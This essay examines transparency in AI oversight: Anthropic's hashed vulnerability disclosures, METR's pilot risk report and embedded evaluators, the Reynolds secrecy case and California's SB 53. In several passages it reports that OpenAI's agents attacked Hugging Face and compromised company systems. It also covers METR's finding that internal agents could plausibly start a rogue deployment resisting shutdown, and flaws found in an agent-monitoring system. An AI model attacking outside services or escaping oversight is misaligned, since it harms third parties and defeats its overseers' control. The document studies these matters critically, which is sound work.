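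The November dashboard does not clearly show whether Anthropic caught up. By August 20, at least 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported by May 22. On November 2 the dashboard listed 95 public records from CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, and 63 advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub. Some of these concern the same flaw, and together they are about a fifth of the 733 identifiers issued. Anthropic can reveal a finding that has no public advisory, so these figures do not show how many disclosures are late. Anthropic could answer Garrity's question directly with a headline figure for revealed and overdue findings.

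A larger number of findings have no deadline, because the 90 days begin only when Anthropic reports a flaw. Candidates outnumbered reports by about 21,400 in May and 32,900 in November. Many of the remaining candidates will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Someone else may find those flaws before Anthropic reports them, and no disclosure rule requires Anthropic to warn the maintainer by a particular date.

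### Whether Anthropic has opened the original hashes

If Anthropic had reported all the flaws behind the 15 hashes by April 7, the last document would have been due on August 20. Some deadlines may be later because Anthropic was still reporting flaws when it published the hashes. It has not given the individual report dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact deadlines.

On July 17 the text of the April post still contained all 15 hashes. One of them concerned a flaw that became public on the morning of the announcement. Under the 45-day convention, its document would normally have appeared around May 22. Anthropic might have added links to the hashes without changing the visible text, and it may have released documents after July 17, so it is unclear whether it has released the document behind any of the hashes.

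Comparing the ledger's hashes with the April ones cannot settle this, because the April hashes used SHA-3-224 on individual reports and demonstrations, while the ledger's use SHA-3-512 on structured records. Even an identical file would produce different values under the two functions.

Anthropic has probably disclosed some of the underlying flaws anyway. In April, Carlini and colleagues described an unfixed flaw in software that runs virtual machines, without naming the software. AWS later fixed a flaw in Firecracker, its program for running virtual machines, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. The descriptions are similar, but nobody has confirmed that the flaws are the same. The ledger also lists a FreeBSD flaw of the same general kind as one behind the April hashes.

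However, disclosing a flaw does not open the commitment, which requires releasing the original document. AWS's bulletin shows that Anthropic found a real problem, but only that document can show what Anthropic had in April. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by publishing a short list of each hash's report date, current status and, if released, original document.

### Independent evidence for the model's abilities

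The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon after its launch. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reproduces AISI's conclusion that the model was "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such models were already improving rapidly. In May, AISI tested a newer version on two simulated networks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version completed an attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

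AISI could run its tests because it had access to the model, much as the CDC could test the type H toxin only after it received the strain. The tests measured whether the model could carry out a long attack in a simulation, so they support Anthropic's claim that it had built an unusually capable model, but not its count of flaws in real software.

Maintainers' fixes are better evidence for the count. Writing and releasing a fix takes work, and a volunteer who maintains a free program gains little by pretending that Anthropic was right. The ledger lists published flaws in well-known software including Linux, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than the number of findings its contractors judged valid. The 629 fixes account for 12% of reported flaws, but fixes arrive later than reports, and a missing fix does not show that a report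 was wrong.

Glasswing partners could also have checked Anthropic's claims, but at first confidentiality agreements limited what they could share. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected in a letter quoted by Gizmodo that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic later loosened the agreements. According to Tech Brew, a spokeswoman said the partners had originally requested them. That is believable, since companies rarely want others to discuss flaws in their products, but it also means the partners' early silence was poor evidence for or against the model.

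### The case that the announcement was marketing

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had not revealed how often the model mistook sound code for flawed code. They thought withholding the model was evidence of seriousness, but wanted independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

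The dashboard shows that outside firms had rejected 367 (5.8%) of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November. This is the kind of figure Schneier and Lie wanted, but it does not give the error rate for candidates that no firm has reviewed.

They also noted that Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If these models can find the same flaws, Anthropic's restrictions protect less than the announcement implied. But Aisle worked from examples Anthropic had already described, and a flaw is much easier to find once someone has announced it. A fairer comparison would give each model the same large set of programs without revealing where the flaws were.

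On the blog flyingpenguin, *The Boy That Cried Mythos* went further. It argued that only seven pages of Mythos Preview's 244-page system card supported the claim that the model was too dangerous to release, and that those pages had no baseline for comparison. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), on the same blog, questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic featured in its announcement. Nicholas Carlini wrote to the blog to confirm that he had found the flaw with that model. The blogger revised the post but maintained that others had reproduced the result with ordinary models. Carlini and his colleagues had already acknowledged that an older Anthropic model could exploit the flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. A hash could not have resolved this argument, because it does not record which model found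 a flaw or how much help the model had.

flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?* contrasts Anthropic's publicity with Project Zero's habit of staying quiet until a fix is out. The contrast is a little out of date, given Project Zero's early notices. But a line in a table attracts far less attention than the launch of a new model with famous corporate partners, so the criticism of Anthropic's publicity remains fair.

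Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful. It also gave up sales by keeping the model off the general market, whereas OpenAI had no product to sell during GPT-2's staged release in 2019. The lost sales were limited because selected organisations could use the model immediately. Anthropic has since expanded Glasswing into three tiers of access, which include a newer Mythos model, and security teams can apply for them (Anthropic, 2026). A restricted launch could therefore both reduce the danger and advertise a product to the customers most likely to want it.

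Anthropic replied to complaints about missing evidence by saying that published flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. This was a good explanation in April, when few maintainers had had time to respond. It becomes weaker as deadlines pass, and it cannot explain why a document is missing for a flaw that was already public when Anthropic made its promise.

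## METR's report on four companies, with a right to withdraw silently

In May 2026, METR published a report on the AI industry for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their internal models and gave it facts they had not made public. None of them could veto the result, but any company could have left partway through without the public learning that it had taken part. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many companies, if any, withdrew, though they can count the hashes that Anthropic has not opened, because it published all 15 on the same day. METR has since investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and placed staff inside Anthropic, on different terms each time.

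### How METR made the report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into one public report. Most outside assessments covered a single model around the time of its release. Such assessments are of limited use if the danger comes from agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that a company already uses internally.

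METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from February 16. METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The work had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public facts about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.
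2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and whether METR had to disclose them anonymously.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It told them this was a notice and not a request for approval, but it did make minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

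The companies therefore controlled which of their secrets METR could publish, but not what METR concluded. METR reached the unflattering conclusion that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, though they could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR said it could state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Some of the evidence came from incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. METR still took some important claims on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

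### The redaction summary statement

METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report to tell readers whether the companies had removed anything important. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. METR would have qualified the statement if a company had removed something highly relevant to METR's conclusions about risk and the text did not mention the removal.

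In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. The new statement addresses only one of them, whether the missing material affected METR's conclusions, and does not cover several kinds of gap.

| What the reader cannot see | What the statement reveals about it |
|---|---|
| An important redacted fact that METR notes in the text | Nothing further; the note tells the reader |
| An important redacted fact that METR does not note | METR would have to qualify the statement |
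| A redacted fact that METR judged less important | Nothing |
| A fact that the company never showed METR | Nothing |
| Facts about a company that withdrew | Probably nothing, since the company would no longer be participating |

A fact that is unimportant to METR's conclusions can also matter a great deal to someone else. A customer might want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. The companies could also make facts anonymous, so the one with the weakest safeguards could avoid being identified, leaving readers to suspect any of the four.

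### The weaknesses METR listed

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Besides the right to leave silently, it described three concessions:

- **Unmarked removals:** companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not mark these removals if it judged them unimportant, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective decision.
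- **Few disputes:** METR set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction.
- **Dropped criticism:** in some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

Each of these practices is fairly mild on its own. Careful writers should drop claims that are hard to defend, but METR described doing this only with unflattering ones. If it kept equally weak flattering claims, the report would be tilted in the companies' favour. The unmarked removals probably tilt it the same way, because a company has more reason to remove details that make it look careless than ones that make it look competent.

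METR said that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and its smaller decisions. A commenter under the report's summary wrote more bluntly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stood by its conclusions. It was the only party likely to reveal most of these concessions, so disclosing them makes the rest of the report easier to believe.

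### Why a silent exit matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that METR begins assessing 1,000 companies and has bad findings about 300 of them. Half of those 300 withdraw, and 5% of the other 700 also withdraw, perhaps because they are short of staff.

| | Bad findings | No bad findings | Share with bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Companies that stay | 150 | 665 | 18% |
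| Companies that leave | 150 | 35 | 81% |

Readers are right to rate the companies that stay above average. If withdrawals were public, readers would also know that a company that left had an 81% chance of bad findings. Silent withdrawal hides this because readers cannot tell a company that left from one that METR never approached. If there were another 1,000 companies that METR never approached, 30% of them with similar problems, a reader should put the chance of bad findings at an absent company at only 38%. A company with bad findings can therefore leave with little damage to its reputation, while companies that METR never approached come under some undeserved suspicion.

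There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, and the four named companies may be the only ones that joined. But a withdrawal would probably not have leaked. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on a non-public model know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. These precautions are a sensible way to protect a company's secrets, but they would also hide its withdrawal.

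Economists have a standard result, often called unravelling, about when silence is damaging. Suppose four companies have safety scores of 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can publish its score or keep it secret. If all four stay silent, the public assumes the average, 70, so the companies with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The public then assumes the average of the other two, 50, so the company with 60 publishes as well. Only the company with 40 stays silent, and everyone can infer that its score is the lowest.

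This reasoning assumes that the public knows every company has a score. If people do not know that a company was assessed, they will not notice its silence, and the company that scored 40 can hide its result. METR could have prevented this by naming the participants at the start, much as Anthropic had let it announce that a review of Opus 4.6 was under way. But some companies might then have refused to join, and a report on four companies that could withdraw silently is probably more useful than a report on two that could not.

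The right to withdraw silently was a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but it should not become permanent. In the similar exercise it tentatively planned for late 2026, METR could let companies withdraw silently only until it delivers their private reports. A company that left before then would not yet know what METR had found, so its departure would be much weaker evidence of a problem.

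### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate a specific failure in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and worked in its offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

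Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they had agreed to answer. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI itself reported that agents had misbehaved in related ways during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could not look into either, nor could they assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

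The day before the agreement, METR published a list of what it thought independent investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the list. OpenAI provided about half of what was on it.

| What METR wanted for such investigations | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model mainly responsible |
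| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators kept asking for more, and after they noted in their drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. To check the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts the messages came from. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended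 after the planned two days, the report would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts, without this check.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warned that its work was often unreliable. The report probably contains errors that nobody has caught.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the text, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report had included more than 100 quotations, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. This was a good solution because readers could tell which words were the agents' own.

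The report includes a redaction summary statement like the one from May. METR would have qualified this one if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the removal, but it did not need to. The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the text. OpenAI had much more influence through its choice of dates and questions, which affected what the investigators saw.

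OpenAI's comments also went beyond confidential facts. In response, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, whereas METR had said that Anthropic's review of its first report in 2025 left the tone unchanged. The investigators admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said that this worry had affected some of their decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and wanted legislation to compel it after severe incidents if companies would not offer it.

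Also on August 26, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand and were not asked to confirm its claims. Headlines such as Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) presented the reports together, so readers could easily have assumed that METR had endorsed both.

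METR accepted worse terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. Between July 21 and August 11, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Withholding details of a flaw in a monitoring system is sensible, especially as the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes, but saying that a passage was redacted would not help anyone exploit the flaw.

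### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

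Early in the negotiations, the terms were less generous. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports.

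The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors, which is a fair concern because a group like METR works with several developers at once. One proposal would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, protecting secrets without restricting what the evaluators could publish.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. It also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard because of the joint group.

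### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, with desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

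Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later, but until then SecureBio has reason to avoid displeasing the company.

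METR's next publications about Anthropic came out under older or broader terms. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but had made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, followed on November 5. Anthropic had no veto over the study's main conclusions about risk.

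The review that Anthropic could have vetoed therefore lost nothing, while the study with more freedom lost most of its best evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen test results for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains them, so the company had far more to protect. Deeper access improves a reviewer's judgement, but it can also make the public rely on it more.

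METR had to qualify the November study's redaction summary because the missing evidence was important to the study's conclusions. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the study estimated that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, but readers at least know how little of it they can see.

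METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic believed they had not reached.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on November 16, two months after Altman's pledge. It names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety problems. Their terms are considerably narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

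| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports, with limits on confidential evidence and on what staff say |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms subject to the agreed scope |
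| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that this was nothing like the employee-level access Altman had promised. The projects are short, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

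In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve individual team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism.

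*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. The limit on what Transluce can discuss is particularly awkward because outsiders can test released models themselves, so they most need a reviewer's results for the internal models that Transluce cannot discuss.

Apollo Research negotiated better protection. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

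Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined, which a right to withdraw silently would prevent. The prospect of a reported refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm statements that are true and harmless. The rule still depends on employees being willing to talk. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

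Employees also have a recent reason to be cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the Hugging Face investigators had relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the data they were given.

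## Courts, statutes and a confidential White House framework

METR and the other outside reviewers see an AI developer's secrets only if the developer agrees. Courts can order people to produce documents, and legislatures can require companies to report dangers, but in practice neither has made secrecy claims easy to check. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld a military secrecy claim without reading the report that the military was withholding, which turned out to be mostly about poor maintenance and other mistakes. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to justify their redactions, but the most serious information goes to officials in confidence, and the state has apparently not penalised anyone yet. The federal government has kept secret its whole procedure for reviewing new models before release, though it could probably publish most of it safely.

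### The B-29 accident report

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force refused to release the material. Its secretary told the trial court that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission", and its chief lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security. The judge ordered the government to let him read the documents so that he could decide for himself. When it refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court agreed with him.

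The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not surrender control of the evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". But he held that a judge should not insist on reading a document, even alone, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The Court found such a danger because the plane had been testing secret equipment, which the accident report might well mention.

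Vinson required the head of the department to make the claim formally, after personally considering the matter. He also said judges should look harder at the claim if the other side badly needs the evidence, although no need is great enough to overcome a real military secret. He thought the widows' need was doubtful because they had declined the Air Force's offer to let them question the surviving crew. But the crew may have known little about how the mechanics had maintained the engine.

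Vinson added that nothing suggested the electronic equipment had caused the accident, so the widows should have been able to prove the cause without touching on secrets. That was also a good reason to give them most of the report, since a judge could have removed the passages about the equipment. Instead the case went back to the trial court, and the widows settled for 75% of their original award.

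### What the report contained

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether discovered that the government had declassified its records of military air accidents, and she ordered those on the B-29 crash that had killed her father. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages that attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records attributed it to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and the secret project had played no part.

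The Supreme Court had expected the report to discuss the secret equipment, but Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade newsletter, found "nothing of the sort" in the documents. That may be slightly too strong, because the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and revealed that the project needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Still, a censor could have removed those details and left the account of the accident intact.

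The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, but the Court declined in June 2003. They then sued in Philadelphia for the money the widows had given up in the settlement, alleging that Air Force officials had lied to the courts. The government denied this, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) reported, and the trial judge dismissed the suit.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. To overturn a judgment after so long, the families had to prove "fraud upon the court", an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was aimed at the court and deceived it. Because their charge depended on the officials having lied under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

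The argument depended on what "its" meant in the Air Force secretary's statement. He had mentioned both the airplane and its equipment, then objected to any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the equipment, about which the report contained almost nothing. The judges thought it more naturally meant the airplane, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in their Supreme Court brief. An accident report on a B-29 contains information about how the plane operates, so on that reading the statement could be true.

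The judges found only that the Air Force had worded its claim loosely enough to be true, not that the report had contained anything worth keeping secret. If the secretary had sworn that particular pages described the secret equipment, the declassified report could have proved him wrong. In a footnote, the judges added that they would have owed the government some deference anyway, because nobody can now be sure which minor details would have interested a Soviet spy. This is a fair point, but a claim that broad can cover any document about any military aircraft.

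Early in the Cold War, the officials may have sincerely thought that every such report should stay secret. But the secrecy also hid the Air Force's mistakes from the families who were suing over them, and they didn't find out for about half a century.

### Reading in private

The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher wrote a book about the case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he thinks the Supreme Court had at least two better options: it could have let the widows keep their full damages, or had the report read privately to see whether the secrecy was justified.

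A private reading by a judge would probably have settled the matter quickly. A judge does not need to understand electronics to notice that a report is mainly about an engine and the people who maintained it. Judges would find it harder to decide whether an enemy could use a squadron's name, and would need advice from someone with a security clearance. A private reading is also one-sided, as the judges in the Phillippi case objected. But a judge has two advantages over a reviewer such as METR, because the government cannot set the judge's questions and the judge does not need to be invited back to hear the next case.

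Fisher's other option deserves more attention than it usually gets. The trial judge had let the Air Force keep the report secret if it was willing to lose the case and pay three widows. A government with an important secret would surely have paid, whereas one that mainly wanted to avoid blame for the crash would have gained much less by refusing to release the report. Having to pay for secrecy therefore gave outsiders some reason to believe the government's claim, but the Supreme Court removed that condition.

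Criminal defendants already have this protection. If the government withholds evidence material to the defence, it may have to let the defendant go free. Vinson refused to extend the protection to civil suits, reasoning that the government chooses to prosecute people but lets them sue it only on terms it has accepted. That is a respectable legal distinction, but it allowed the Air Force to keep its secret and avoid paying a quarter of the damages the widows were first awarded.

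Fisher told Congress in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the government had misled the courts in the case that established the privilege. Whether or not officials meant to mislead them, the justices relied on a description of a document that none of them had seen.

### The Vaughn index

A Vaughn index helps a judge review the government's decision to withhold records when there are too many to read in full. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1973 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets people request federal records. The agency has to list each record it withholds and explain which legal exemption applies and why. Unlike a Glomar response, the index confirms that the records exist.

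The person requesting the records can then contest specific entries, and the judge can privately read the few records whose withholding looks doubtful. In the B-29 case, an index might have listed the engine's maintenance history, the crew's statements and the mission description separately. The Air Force could easily have defended withholding the mission description, but it would have had to explain how an engine's repair record could reveal secrets about electronic equipment.

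An index can still be misleading, because an official can describe a document so vaguely that nobody knows what to contest, and the list includes only what the agency looked for and found. A document's title can also be secret. But these are much smaller problems than having no list at all. Anthropic's footnotes to the redactions in its Opus 4.6 report worked similarly to an index.

### California's rules on redaction

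California turned a version of this practice into law for AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Information | Who receives it | When | What the public learns |
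|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Everyone | Always online; changes within 30 days | The text, with any redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | Everyone | By the model's release | The summary, with any redactions |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
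| Critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | No separate public notice |

A developer may redact a document it publishes under the law only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Unlike the list in Anthropic's own policy, this one is closed, so a developer may not redact something merely because it is embarrassing. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and most of what Anthropic removed from its early risk reports would probably qualify.

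The developer must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This resembles a Vaughn index, except that no judge routinely reviews the result. The exception for sensitive descriptions is necessary because a precise description can reveal the secret. But it could also allow entries as uninformative as the "[Appendix redacted]" in Anthropic's February risk report, a voluntary document that may not have been subject to the law.

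Developers must keep the unredacted version for five years. That could be very useful in a lawsuit, because a company cannot lawfully destroy the evidence that a redaction hid something improper. But the law doesn't require anyone in government to read the full version in the meantime. It also doesn't require the developer to publish a hash of that version, though doing so would take almost no effort.

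A company can also avoid the redaction rules by writing less. The law requires only a summary of each risk assessment and its results. Leaving a fact out of that summary does not count as a redaction, so the company does not have to explain it. METR faced the same difficulty with Anthropic's private answers to its questions.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule mainly protects against false reassurance, but it should also cover a developer that invents a frightening capability to impress investors. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The California toxin researchers'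 mistake was apparently sincere, but under a rule like this they would also have had to show that relying on those antitoxin tests was reasonable.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. This is small relative to revenue, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If an improper redaction had a one in ten chance of leading to the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000, which a company might accept to protect a product launch. Smaller frontier developers share some of the duties, but the civil penalty does not apply to them.

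Employees may be the only people who know that a redaction or a public statement is dishonest. SB 53 prohibits any contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Under this rule, OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully have prevented such a report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on their response.

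If a developer punishes a covered employee for making a report, the employee only has to prove that the report contributed to the decision. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Covered employees are therefore in a much better position than OpenAI's former staff were.

However, a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger in unrelated work may not qualify, and the definition does not mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that helps less when a danger breaks no law, which was the main complaint of the Right to Warn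 letter.

The new protection also does not clearly cover an employee who goes to a newspaper or an outside evaluator. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 make that gap more worrying. For embedded evaluators to be a serious check on these companies, the law should let staff speak to them as freely as to the attorney general.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

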